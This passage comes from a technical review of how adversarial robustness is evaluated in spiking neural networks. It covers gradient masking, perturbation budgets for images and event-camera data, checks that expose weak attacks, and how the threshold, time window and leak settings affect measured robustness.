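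Results from other teams suggest that the effect is partly real and partly due to gradient masking. Xu and colleagues attacked an undefended 18-layer SNN of the same family and succeeded on about 93 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures it had classified correctly. For Luu and Luu's 18-layer network with max pooling, the success rate was 53 per cent. The two networks differ in encoding and training, so the gap is only suggestive. The model with a penalty for dense gradients is a better test, because Wang and colleagues attacked it and its counterparts in the same way. Its robust accuracy fell from 39.63 to 23.00 per cent, but it remained the most robust of the five models. Sparse gradients therefore accounted for some of its apparent robustness, but not all of it.

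Luu and Luu acknowledge that unreliable gradients may have influenced their benchmark results, and they call for stronger attacks on SNNs with very sparse gradients. One test would be to generate adversarial inputs on the average-pooling network and try them on the max-pooling one. If they lowered accuracy more than PGD run directly on the max-pooling network, masking would be the explanation.

### What a failed attack shows

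The network of parallel spiking neurons still classified 2,138 of 10,000 test pictures correctly after the attack with the training surrogate, but only 144 after ASSG. The first attack therefore missed misclassified versions of at least 1,994 pictures within the same perturbation budget, even though it ran for 100 iterations with full access to the network and was thorough by the usual standards of the field.

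A failed attack thus shows only that one search, with a particular surrogate, step rule, length and starting point, found no adversarial example. The failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the tester has tried several surrogates of varying sharpness, continued until the loss stopped rising, and found that a search without gradients does no better. Even then, the surviving images have not been proven robust. When Wang and colleagues changed only the weight of the deviation term in ASSG, from 1.5 to 3.5, the success rate on the standard model rose from 88.44 to 89.30 per cent, as the attack succeeded on another 86 of the 1,156 remaining images.

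## How large an attack to test against

Most of the success rates on still pictures reported so far are for a single attack budget, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel. An evaluator who chooses a budget makes a claim about one set of altered inputs and assumes that none of the alterations changes the correct answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack from outside the set does not refute the claim. If a developer claims robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and an attacker succeeds by blackening ten pixels, the claim is still true, though it may be of little use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a testable claim: 90 per cent accuracy under l∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

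### The 8/255 convention

A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to eight of its 256 levels. Mądry and colleagues used this size for CIFAR-10 in 2017. SNN researchers use it too, including Ding, Pan and colleagues in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), where they note that attack sizes for images are typically whole multiples of 1/255.

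For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, or about 76 levels. The sizes differ because some pictures stay recognisable under larger changes than others. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read a digit at 0.3, while changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial training of the digit network failed at sizes above 0.3, where the changes are plainly visible. The customary sizes are therefore small enough that the correct answer stays the same and a defence can have some effect. This makes them convenient for comparing defences, but a developer cannot infer from them what a camera or an attacker will do to the input.

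A limit of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture move up to eight levels either way. That gives 17 settings per value and about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible pictures, if no value is near the end of its range. The limit still excludes many ordinary changes. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along a sharp edge by far more than eight levels, and a sticker or a reflection also causes changes that large. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests with rotations, shifts and common image faults for any defence meant to be general.

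The size of the attack also affects how robust a network appears. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, PGD succeeded against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 10.68 per cent of pictures at 2/255 and 62.16 per cent at 8/255. (Some of the paper's rates for this network are lower than its clean error of 9.35 per cent, so they must leave out pictures that it already misclassified.) Against an undefended network, the rates were 69.62 and 100 per cent, so a test at 8/255 could not distinguish that network from a weaker one.

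### Adding and deleting events

For binary event grids, the budget is usually the number of entries changed. Adding an event changes a 0 to a 1, and deleting one changes a 1 to a 0. Lun and colleagues designed their sparse dynamic attack to keep the number of changes small. It uses gradients from their potential-dependent surrogate to pick promising entries, flips each one to measure its actual effect on the output, and adds useful flips until the network's prediction changes. It then removes the weakest flips as long as the prediction stays wrong.

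The attacks targeted 100 correctly classified recordings from each of three datasets: CIFAR10-DVS, DVS-Gesture (eleven hand gestures) and N-MNIST (an event-camera version of the MNIST handwritten digits). Each recording had ten time bins.

| Dataset | Success with fewer than 200 changes | Success with fewer than 800 changes | Median number of changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 63% | 99% | 171 |
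| DVS-Gesture | 21% | 52% | 769.5 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 38% | 82% | 303 |

The attack succeeded on every recording when the number of changes was unlimited. A CIFAR10-DVS recording has 327,680 entries, so 800 changes affect 0.24 per cent of them. But many entries are empty, so 800 changes are a larger share of the spikes, about 0.8 per cent. This is based on Yu and colleagues, who give 4,000 spikes as 3.84 per cent of the spikes in such a recording.

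The medians are only upper bounds on the number of changes needed, because a better attack might need fewer. SpikeFool, an older attack, also succeeded on all 100 CIFAR10-DVS recordings but needed a median of 491 changes. The number of changes can also vary widely between recordings. On DVS-Gesture, some needed so many more than others that the mean was 1,732, more than twice the median.

### Flipping encoded spikes

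With rate encoding, an attacker who has access to the encoder's output can flip spikes directly. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu, 2025) limited this attacker to k flips per time step. On a CIFAR-10 network with four time steps and no adversarial training, accuracy fell from 78.79 to 44.31 per cent with k = 10 and to 28.74 per cent with k = 20. On ImageNet-100, whose images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10's, ten flips per step lowered accuracy only from 71.22 to 67.06 per cent.

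To compare flips with pixel changes, Mukhoty and colleagues looked for the value of k that corresponds to 8/255. Encoding the same CIFAR-10 picture twice already gives different spikes in about 994 of the 3,072 places at each step. If the attacker changes the brightness x of each pixel by δ, the expected number of differences changes by

k = |Σ δ · (1 − 2x)|

For attacks of size 8/255, this averaged about ten, but only four with their signed rate encoding, which subtracts the average image and represents negative values with negative spikes.

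The result also depends on how spike flips are counted. In the formula, a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) contributes nothing, however far the attacker moves it. If the encoder instead uses the same random numbers before and after the attack, a spike flips only when its random number lies between the old and new brightness, which happens with probability |δ|. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 then flips about 96 spikes per step, not ten. A comparison at k = 10 may therefore give the spike-flipping attacker a much smaller budget than the pixel attacker.

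### Moving spikes in time

The attacker that Yu and colleagues studied can only shift events in time. Each pixel has one row of time bins for increases in brightness and another for decreases, and events can move only along their own row, within the recording. Each bin holds at most one event, so an event can move only into a bin that is empty or whose event has already moved away. Every pixel keeps the same number of events, so a monitor that only counts events cannot detect the attack.

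If δᵢ is the number of bins by which event i moves, the three budgets are

largest shift: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

total shift: Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

number moved: the count of events with δᵢ ≠ 0 is at most ε

Events move by whole bins, so the attack cannot follow a gradient directly. It gives every event a score for each possible move and converts the scores into probabilities. From these it builds two versions of the recording. In the soft version, each event spreads over several bins in proportion to its probabilities. For the strict version, the algorithm goes through all moves from the most to the least probable and makes each one that the capacity rule and the remaining budget allow. The network classifies the strict version, so every input tested is a permitted one, while the gradient comes from the soft version. Each iteration adjusts the scores to increase

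J = loss − 20 · overcrowding − 10 · budget excess

Overcrowding measures how far the expected number of events in a bin exceeds one, and budget excess measures how far the soft version exceeds the total-shift or number-moved budget. The attack runs for 20 iterations under a largest-shift budget and 40 under the others. It is not guaranteed to find the most harmful retiming, and its success depends heavily on these details. In one test on DVS-Gesture, removing the budget term lowered the success rate from 98.5 to 76.6 per cent.

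The team attacked three SNNs on each of the same three datasets, with white-box access and ten time bins. They used only correctly classified recordings: all those in the DVS-Gesture test set, 1,000 from N-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR10-DVS. The table gives the success rates for one convolutional network, VGGSNN, on DVS-Gesture.

| Budget | Size | Success, binary grid | Success, integer grid |
|---|---|---|---|
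| Largest shift | 1 bin | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| | 2 bins | 100% | 79.9% |
| | 3 bins | 100% | 85.0% |
| Total shift | 2,000 bins | 53.3% | 14.7% |
| | 4,000 bins | 89.8% | 31.9% |
| | 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| Number moved | 1,000 | 55.8% | 21.6% |
| | 2,000 | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| | 4,000 | 98.9% | 67.4% |

On binary grids, attacks that shifted events by at most one bin succeeded on 92.1 to 100 per cent of recordings across all the networks and datasets. This limit still lets the attacker move every event in the recording. Attacks that moved 4,000 events, or 2.45 per cent of the spikes in a gesture recording, succeeded on 98.5 to 99.2 per cent of DVS-Gesture recordings and 73 to 100 per cent of CIFAR10-DVS recordings, depending on the network.

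The attack succeeded less often on integer grids than on binary ones, even though the published algorithm moves a bin's whole count at once and so can shift several events in a single move. The team's explanation is that counts change more smoothly over time than binary values, which record only whether any event occurred.

An attack budget stated in bins must also give the bin width, because the width affects how often the attack succeeds. Moving 4,000 events on the binary grid succeeded on 98.9 per cent of recordings with ten bins, but on only 13.3 per cent with 40. Finer bins leave more occupied entries, so 4,000 is a smaller share of them, and a shift of one bin covers only a quarter of the time.

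### Why the budgets do not convert

To illustrate the problem, suppose a single row of eight bins has events in bins 2, 3 and 4. The row feeds the neuron from the first table, which has leak factor 0.5 and threshold 1, through a weight of 0.60. The potential reaches 0.60 at step 2, 0.90 at step 3 and 1.05 at step 4, when the neuron fires.

| Change | Events afterwards | Largest shift | Total shift | Number moved | Entries changed | Neuron fires |
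|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last event one bin later | 2, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | never |
| Last event four bins later | 2, 3, 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | never |
| All events one bin later | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | step 5 |
| First event jumps over the others | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | step 5 |
| Last event deleted | 2, 3 | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed | 1 | never |

Moving one of the three events by one bin stops the neuron from spiking, while moving all three by one bin only delays the spike, so a larger total shift does not mean more harm. The same delayed input can be counted as three moves of one bin, if every event moves one bin later, or as one move of three bins, if the first event moves past the other two. A timing budget only covers moving events, so no budget of any size permits deleting an event.

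Some budgets contain others. Moving n events changes at most 2n entries, so a network that withstands every change of up to 2n entries also withstands every way of moving n events. The reverse does not hold, and a certificate for an l1 budget on pixel values guarantees nothing about timing. The smallest timing budget, one event moved by one bin, allows at most two alternatives per event, few enough to test them all.

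Comparisons between attacks also depend on how their size is measured. On the binary gesture recordings, Yu and colleagues found that moving 4,000 events succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time, while changing 4,000 entries with the sparse attack succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time. But each move can change two entries, so 4,000 moves can change 8,000. Moving 2,000 events, which changes at most 4,000 entries, succeeded 87.2 per cent of the time, reducing the lead over the sparse attack from about 14 points to two. Defences can also affect the two attacks differently. When the team smoothed every recording over neighbouring time bins, 4,000 moves still succeeded on 68.5 per cent of the recordings that the network classified correctly with smoothing but no attack, compared with 30.2 per cent for 4,000 changed entries. The smoothing also cut clean accuracy from 95.14 to 56.25 per cent.

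### Checks on the budget and the attack

Carlini and colleagues describe several checks that can expose a poorly chosen attack size or a weak attack, even when nobody knows the true worst case. One is to report the success rate at increasing sizes until the attack always succeeds. When Yu and colleagues moved 4,000 events in binary gesture recordings, two networks looked equally fragile, with attack success rates of 98.5 and 98.9 per cent, but with 1,000 moves the rates were 27.7 and 55.8 per cent.

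An attack's success rate should not fall as its budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one permits. The retiming attack fails this check on some adversarially trained networks. One network, trained on integer grids, had a robust accuracy of 40.62 per cent against shifts of one bin and 43.40 per cent against shifts of up to three. The test set has 288 recordings, so the attack failed with the larger budget on at least eight recordings that it had broken with the smaller one. The extra choices probably made the search harder. A tester can correct the figures by counting a recording as broken at every budget above the smallest one at which the attack succeeded.

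An attack with no size limit should succeed on almost every input, since it could replace the input with a real example of another class. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an l∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image uniform grey, so a reported accuracy above random guessing at that budget means the attack is failing.

Yu and colleagues report what looks like such a failure. They adapted the sparse attack to integer grids and tried to make the network choose a randomly selected wrong gesture. Even with no limit on the number of changes, the attack succeeded on only about 34 per cent of recordings. They conclude that targeted attacks on event grids are inherently difficult. But the network recognises genuine recordings of the gestures about 95 per cent of the time, so an attacker free to write any recording could do far better by substituting a genuine recording of the target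 gesture. The adapted attack could insert events only at the dataset's average count, which may explain part of the gap, but a weak search is at least as likely an explanation. The check needs more care when the attack can only retime events, because events can never leave their pixel and even an unlimited attacker may be unable to cause an error.

The attack must also be able to reach the edge of the budget. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of iterations needed grows with the permitted change and shrinks with the step size. For PGD starting at the original picture, the number of steps times the step size must be at least ε. From a random starting point, a pixel may have to move up to 2ε to cross the whole permitted range. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* allows for this by using 40 steps of 2ε/40 each. If a tester keeps ten steps of 1/255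 while raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255, no pixel can move more than 10/255. Accuracy then levels off, and the network looks robust to large changes that the attack never tried.

An attack that can reach far enough may still search poorly. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests at 8/255, accuracy fell from 38.78 per cent after seven PGD steps to 31.13 per cent after 40. It is again a warning sign if a single-step attack beats a longer one. When Lun and colleagues used the rate gradient to attack an ImageNet network, FGSM succeeded on 4.97 per cent of pictures and PGD on only 2.84 per cent. PGD with their own surrogate succeeded on all of them, so the low figures were due to the attack rather than the network's robustness.

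### From a sensor and an attacker to a budget

Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to justify any distance limit by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a real machine, the evaluator first has to establish where the attacker can act. Placing objects in the scene allows different changes from shining a light into the camera, and access to the data cable may let an attacker write any event. The evaluator then records the same scene with and without the interference, passes both recordings through the machine's own preprocessing, and compares what reaches the network. The largest difference over many trials, plus a margin, gives the limit, and the pattern of the differences shows which distance measure fits.

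Suppose a spot of light brightens 200 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by 60 levels and leaves the rest unchanged. An l∞ budget would have to be 60/255 to include this change, but it would then also allow changes of that size to every value, enough to make most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. A budget that allows large changes only within a movable patch of 200 values matches the threat much more closely.

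Yu and colleagues justify their timing budgets by the jitter and readout delay of event cameras, but do not measure either. A rough calculation suggests that real jitter is far smaller than their budgets. They cite an event camera with a latency of 15 microseconds. In a one-second recording with ten bins, each bin is 100 milliseconds wide. Even if event times varied by the full 15 microseconds in either direction, only events within 15 microseconds of a bin's edge could change bins. That is about 0.03 per cent of evenly spread events, or 30 in a recording of 100,000. A largest-shift budget of one bin lets all 100,000 move.

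A budget based on this camera would therefore allow only events near an edge to cross it. The high success rates of retiming apply to an attacker who can delay events on purpose, for example by tampering with the software that reads the sensor. To test against that attacker, the evaluator would need to find out how many events the software could delay and for how long.

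## Experiments that vary threshold, time window and leak

The firing threshold, the time window and the leak factor are settings that a conventional network lacks. If some values made an SNN harder to attack, a developer could gain robustness by choosing them before training. Several groups have trained the same network with different values and attacked each version. They found large differences in how well the versions withstood attack, but a version may do better because it is more robust or because the attack works poorly on it.

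### A grid of thresholds and windows

El-Allami and colleagues varied the threshold and the time window together in a spiking version of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a network for every pair of values on a grid around the defaults (a threshold of 1 and a window of 64 steps) and dropped networks with a clean accuracy below 70 per cent. They then attacked the rest with white-box PGD at several perturbation sizes and recorded the share of test images on which the attack failed.

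Networks with similar accuracy on clean inputs responded very differently to attack. With a threshold of 0.25 and a window of 56, accuracy fell from 95 to 8 per cent under an attack of size 1. With a threshold of 0.75 and a window of 72, it fell by only 6 points from 97 per cent. At size 1.5, a network with a threshold of 1 and a window of 48 was highly robust, but shortening the window to 32 made it only moderately robust. The network with the 48 window beat a conventional LeNet-5 by up to 85 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points. A network with a threshold of 2.25 and a window of 56 did worse than the LeNet-5.

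El-Allami and colleagues concluded that high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Their successful attacks are enough to support this, because the network whose accuracy fell to 8 per cent is fragile regardless of the attack's quality. They also concluded that SNNs are inherently robust with the right threshold and time window. This is less certain because it rests on failed attacks, and a stronger attack might have succeeded.

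Chance may also have affected the results in the grid. Even without an attack, some pairs of values gave less than 16 per cent accuracy while their neighbours gave more than 89. This suggests that training sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the settings, such as the random starting weights. The paper gives one result per pair and mentions no repeated training runs, so the difference between windows of 32 and 48 may be partly due to chance. Picking the best pair from a large grid increases the risk of being misled, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to chance.

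### What an attack of size 1 can do

The paper gives attack sizes but does not state how it scales the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of size 1 can turn any picture into any other, so an accuracy of about 91 per cent under that attack means only that PGD failed to find changes that would fool the network.

The team may have used a different pixel scale. They built their networks with the Norse software library, whose tutorial *Training an MNIST classifier* subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel and divides the result by 0.3081, so black becomes −0.42 and white 2.82. On this scale, an attack of size 1 covers 0.31 of the original pixel range, close to the customary 0.3 for digits, and one of size 1.5 covers 0.46.

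The results for the conventional network favour this second reading. In a preliminary experiment, it stayed more accurate than the SNN up to perturbation size 0.5, and its accuracy dropped sharply only beyond that. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, a competent attack would have reduced its accuracy to chance at that size. On the tutorial's scale, 0.5 is only 0.15 of the pixel range, so an undefended network could plausibly still classify many digits correctly.

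If the team also used the tutorial's encoder, the encoder explains part of the pattern. It treats each pixel value as a constant input to a leaky neuron, whose potential climbs towards that value, so the neuron spikes only if the value exceeds its threshold. An attack of size 1 can raise a black pixel to 0.58 and lower a white one to 1.82. With a threshold of 0.75 or 1, black pixels still never spike and white pixels still do. With a threshold of 0.25, the attacker can make the whole background spike, and with 2.25, silence every white pixel. El-Allami and colleagues found the first two of these networks robust and the last two fragile.

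This explanation assumes that the experiments varied the encoder's threshold along with the others. It also fits the results less well at size 1.5, because a perturbation that large can raise a black pixel to 1.08, just above a threshold of 1. If the explanation is right, some of the robustness is real but depends on the digits being almost entirely black and white. The same settings would not protect a photograph, which has many mid-tones close to any threshold.

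The paper does not give the number of PGD steps either. Anyone relying on the figures should check the team's released code for the pixel scaling, number of steps and random seeds.

### How the threshold changes the attacker's gradient

Another problem with a threshold sweep is that the threshold alone doesn't determine a network's robustness. Suppose we double every threshold in a trained SNN that uses the neuron equations given earlier, along with every weight and bias that feeds a spiking neuron. All membrane potentials double too, so every neuron spikes at the same steps as before. The new network gives the same answer to every input and therefore has the same adversarial examples.

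The attacker's gradient nevertheless changes, because the surrogate keeps its width while the potentials move further from the threshold. With the arctan surrogate of sharpness 2, the gradient factor of a neuron at distance 0.01 from the threshold is about 11 times that of a neuron at distance 1. The doubling changes these distances to 0.02 and 2, which raises the ratio to about 40. The attack then relies more on the few neurons near the threshold and may fail on pictures where it succeeded before.

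Raising the threshold while keeping the surrogate fixed can make a network appear more robust when it is not. ASSG, a surrogate that adapts to each neuron, largely avoids this because it widens in proportion to the distances between membrane potentials and the threshold. The threshold can still affect the trained network, since training starts from weights of a fixed size and uses a surrogate of fixed width.

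### Neurons close to the threshold

The view of Wang, Zhang and colleagues that neurons near the threshold make SNNs fragile would explain more generally why such settings matter. Their first theorem adds a random disturbance to a neuron's potential V, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability that the neuron changes its output is

P = 1 − Φ(|V − θ| / σ)

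Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the neuron in the first table, with an input of 0.60 and σ = 0.05, the probability of a change is practically zero at step 1, 2.3 per cent at step 2 and 16 per cent at step 3.

The theorem describes random noise, but an attacker chooses the disturbance. Lowering that neuron's input by 0.03 at every step always removes the spike at step 3. Distance from the threshold still matters against an attacker, but the theorem's probability does not measure the worst case.

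A second argument in the paper bounds how far an attack of size ε can move the network's output. To first order, the bound is ε² times the squared size of the output's gradient. Surrogate gradients are largest near the threshold, so having fewer neurons near it lowers the bound. But the derivation assumes a smooth function, and an SNN is not smooth, so the bound applies to the smooth approximation that the attacker uses. A smaller gradient in that approximation may weaken the attack without making the network safer.

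The paper's second theorem divides the possible inputs into regions where no neuron changes its spikes, and within each region it treats the network as a linear function plus a constant. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which proposes another training method, uses the same division. But if the first layer turns pixels into spikes, later layers receive only those spikes. The output is then constant inside each region and jumps at the edges, and the slope inside a region does not limit the size of a jump.

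#### Moving potentials away from the threshold

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this account, called threshold guarding optimisation (TGO). It adds a penalty to the loss for every neuron closer to its threshold than a margin δ:

penalty = average of max(0, δ − |V − θ|)

The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises during training, because a large initial weight prevents the network from learning. The method also adds random noise to the membrane potential, so a small disturbance near the threshold changes the probability of a spike instead of switching the spike on or off.

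The next table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a 16-layer network with four time steps under direct attacks of size 8/255, with either 7 or 40 PGD steps. Regularised adversarial training also limits how strongly each layer can amplify a disturbance.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with TGO | 88.79% | 51.40% | 11.67% | 0.45% |
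| Adversarial | 91.32% | 39.14% | 21.15% | 12.93% |
| Adversarial with TGO | 88.16% | 63.03% | 42.52% | 20.11% |
| Regularised adversarial | 91.44% | 42.02% | 23.90% | 14.18% |
| Regularised adversarial with TGO | 87.33% | 69.16% | 54.59% | 33.13% |

With ordinary training, TGO raises accuracy under FGSM from 14 to 51 per cent, but accuracy falls below half a per cent under 40-step PGD, so nearly all of the gain was resistance to a weak attack. When combined with adversarial training, TGO keeps a lead under 40-step PGD, though a much smaller one than under seven-step PGD.

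A further experiment tested the penalty and the noise separately on an 11-layer CIFAR-100 network with regularised adversarial training. The penalty implements the paper's central idea of keeping potentials away from the threshold. Alone, it raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.9 to 26.2 per cent, but it lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD, the longest attack in this test, from 6.9 to 6.2 per cent. It also lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points. The noise alone raised accuracy under 40-step PGD to 9.1 per cent, and the two together raised it to 9.3 per cent.

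The noise makes the attacker's gradients random, so in one test on CIFAR-100 Wang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over three draws. They compared TGO with the penalty for dense gradients, both combined with adversarial training, under a PGD attack that tries several wrong answers. After seven iterations, accuracy was 21.23 per cent with TGO and 16.88 per cent with the penalty, but after 40 it was 7.40 and 7.33 per cent. Three draws are few, so an attacker who averaged over more might lower TGO's accuracy further.

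These experiments do not show that counting neurons near the threshold predicts robustness. TGO cut the number of these neurons by about 40 per cent, but without adversarial training the network still failed on almost every picture.

### Leak

A neuron with more leak forgets earlier input faster. Sharmin and colleagues proposed that this makes an SNN more robust because it spikes less often. They worked out how many steps n a neuron needs to reach its threshold θ from a constant input I. Without a spike, the potential after n steps is I · (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ). Setting this equal to θ gives

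1/n = log λ / log(1 − (θ/I) · (1 − λ))

If the input at each time step is a tenth of the threshold, the neuron needs about 10.5 steps to reach the threshold with a leak factor λ of 0.99, and 13.5 steps with 0.95. At 0.90 it never reaches the threshold. More leak, which means a smaller λ, therefore reduces spiking.

More leak can increase the effect of a disturbance. Cutting the input by 5 per cent lowers the spike rate by 5.3 per cent at λ = 0.99 and by 7.2 per cent at λ = 0.95, where the neuron leaks more. Leak limits how far both the disturbance and the signal can accumulate.

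Sharmin and colleagues trained five-layer CIFAR-10 networks with different leak factors and attacked them with adversarial inputs made on a conventional network. Lowering the leak factor to 0.95 raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD by 3 to 6 points, while clean accuracy varied by about 2 points. But a spiking neuron without leak behaves much like a conventional unit, and leak reduces that similarity. The adversarial inputs may therefore have transferred less well to the leaky networks, even if those networks were just as vulnerable.

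White-box results provide less evidence that leak improves robustness. Bu and colleagues found that their rate-gradient attack was less sensitive to neuron settings than the usual surrogate-gradient attack, so some of the variation in measured robustness between leak factors came from the attack itself.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed ASSG, compared four types of neuron in otherwise identical CIFAR-10 networks that used adversarial training and four time steps. The table gives attack success as a share of all test images. LIF-2 is a variant of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

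| Neuron type | Clean accuracy | Success, HART | Success, training surrogate | Success, ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 78.69% | 79.49% | 75.11% | 88.44% |
| LIF-2 | 79.68% | 73.50% | 73.15% | 82.40% |
| Integrate-and-fire, no leak | 77.21% | 65.22% | 76.54% | 90.47% |
| Parallel spiking neuron | 77.37% | 43.43% | 78.62% | 98.56% |

A tester who used only HART would rank the parallel and leak-free neurons as the most robust, but under ASSG they are the two least robust. Under ASSG the leaky network keeps 11.56 per cent accuracy and the leak-free one 9.53, a small difference that agrees with Sharmin and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 the leak-free network keeps more accuracy than the leaky one, 8.84 per cent against 6.81, despite its lower clean accuracy, so these results do not support a general rule that leak improves robustness.

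### Where an SNN works at all

Leak and threshold also interact. Under constant input, a neuron of the form above can spike only if its input exceeds (1 − λ) · θ. If the threshold is too high or the leak too strong, whole layers produce no spikes.

Mazurek, Caputa and Wielgosz (2025), in *Analyzing Internal Activity and Robustness of SNNs Across Neuron Parameter Space*, mapped the leak and threshold values at which SNNs remain usable. They trained a convolutional and a fully connected network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 over a grid of these values, and recorded accuracy and the total number of spikes. Above a certain threshold, spiking dropped sharply and accuracy often fell to chance. The best values depended on the task. The convolutional network did best with a threshold of about 1.3 on MNIST and about 0.34 on CIFAR-10.

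Settings near the edge of this region can produce misleading results in a robustness sweep. A silent network gives the same answer to every input, so no attack can change that answer. El-Allami and colleagues excluded such networks with their 70 per cent accuracy filter, but 70 per cent is lenient for MNIST. One convolutional network in Mazurek and colleagues' grid would have passed with 76 per cent accuracy, whereas the most accurate one exceeded 99 per cent and used about 28 times as many spikes.

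Mazurek and colleagues also tested two other networks under what they call adversarial noise. They showed each picture for ten steps and replaced randomly chosen steps with random noise, one after another, until the network made a mistake. Neurons in the same layer then spiked more in unison. In one network trained on digits, the number of very highly correlated pairs of neurons in the layer before the output rose from 0 to 2,106. The test used no gradient and no search for harmful changes, and the team did not vary the leak or threshold. It therefore does not show whether networks inside the usable region resist an attacker better than those near its edge.

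### Longer time windows

Findings on the time window conflict. Sharmin and colleagues used rate encoding and trained their five-layer CIFAR-10 network with windows of 50 to 150 steps. Accuracy under black-box FGSM was about 5 points higher with 50 steps than with 150, and clean accuracy was only 1.4 points lower (87.5 against 88.9 per cent). The window made almost no difference for SNNs converted from conventional networks, which ran for 300 to 2,000 steps.

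Random variation in the input spikes is a more likely cause than the one they suggest, which is that a short window rounds the input more coarsely and so removes small changes. Rounding alone cannot account for the effect, because over 50 steps a pixel's spike rate can take values 0.02 apart, and the attack moves the pixel by 0.031. For a mid-grey pixel, the rate varies with a standard deviation of 0.071 over 50 steps, 0.041 over 150 and 0.011 over 2,000. This variation is larger than the attack at 50 and 150 steps but only about a third of its size at 2,000, which fits the lack of any effect in the converted networks. A network trained with a short window receives noisier images and may learn to rely less on fine detail.

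Wang, Zhao and colleagues used direct encoding, adversarial training and white-box attacks, and found that the longer of two windows did better.

| Dataset | Window | Clean accuracy | Success, training surrogate | Success, ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 78.69% | 75.11% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 78.98% | 70.20% | 79.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 51.90% | 88.26% | 93.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 51.87% | 85.19% | 89.14% |

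On CIFAR-10, doubling the window from four to eight steps raised robust accuracy under ASSG from 11.56 to 20.26 per cent. Direct encoding adds no random variation for a longer window to average out, so the mechanism in the rate-encoded networks cannot explain this gain. The longer window may help by reducing the effect of each spike, since losing one changes a neuron's rate by an eighth over eight steps, compared with a quarter over four.

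The attack may also have been weaker on the longer window, because its gradient passes back through twice as many steps and accumulates more error. Switching from the training surrogate to ASSG widened the gap between the two windows from 4.9 to 8.7 points, which suggests that the training surrogate alone did not create the gap. But ASSG's gradient could also accumulate more error over the longer window, and its success rate was still rising after 100 iterations. Mathematical certificates suggest the opposite trend, since the largest attack they guarantee the network will withstand shrinks as the window grows.

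The two studies differ in encoding, training, attack and attacker knowledge, and their time windows do not overlap. Their results do not contradict each other, but a developer cannot use either one to decide whether to choose a longer window for a new network.

### A sweep that separates the explanations

When one setting keeps more accuracy under attack than another, the reason may be that larger input changes are needed to fool its network. The attack may instead be weakened by masked gradients. The setting may also have lowered clean accuracy, which can make a network look more robust in several ways.

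The choice of measure can make a less accurate network look more robust. Suppose an attack lowers one network's accuracy from 97 to 60 per cent and another's from 75 to 55 per cent. The attack succeeds on 38 per cent of the pictures that the first network had classified correctly, and on 27 per cent for the second. By that measure the second network looks more robust, although it classifies fewer attacked pictures correctly. A less accurate network may also actually be less sensitive to small changes because it ignores fine detail. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a trade-off for rate encoding, which is generally more robust than direct encoding but noticeably less accurate on clean pictures. A conventional network might gain as much robustness by giving up the same accuracy.

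Each explanation predicts something different about what happens to the lead when the tester changes the test.

| Test | Real margin | Masked gradients | Lower clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer attacks with several surrogates | Lead remains | Lead shrinks or reverses | Lead remains |
| Harmful inputs made on the other networks | Few additional successes | Many successes where the direct attack failed | Few additional successes |
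| Comparison at equal clean accuracy | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead disappears |

A useful sweep would scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and test attack sizes up to 0.5, where accuracy should fall to chance. For each combination of threshold, window and leak, the tester would train at least five networks from different random starting weights and report the spread in accuracy. If two settings differ by less than networks with the same setting do, the difference needs no explanation beyond the random starting weights.

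The tester would then attack every network with ASSG, a rate-gradient attack and a gradient-free search. The number of iterations should vary between settings, because a network with a longer window may need more. The tester would also try every adversarial input on all the other networks and count an image as broken if any of these inputs succeeds.

Two controls would help the tester interpret the results. For each threshold, the tester can copy a trained network and double all thresholds and incoming weights in the copy, which leaves its answers unchanged. Any difference in attack success between the copy and the original is then an error of the attack, and a difference between thresholds is meaningful only if it is larger than this error. The tester can also train conventional networks to the same range of clean accuracies as the SNNs, for example by stopping training early, and compare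 each SNN with a conventional network of equal accuracy.

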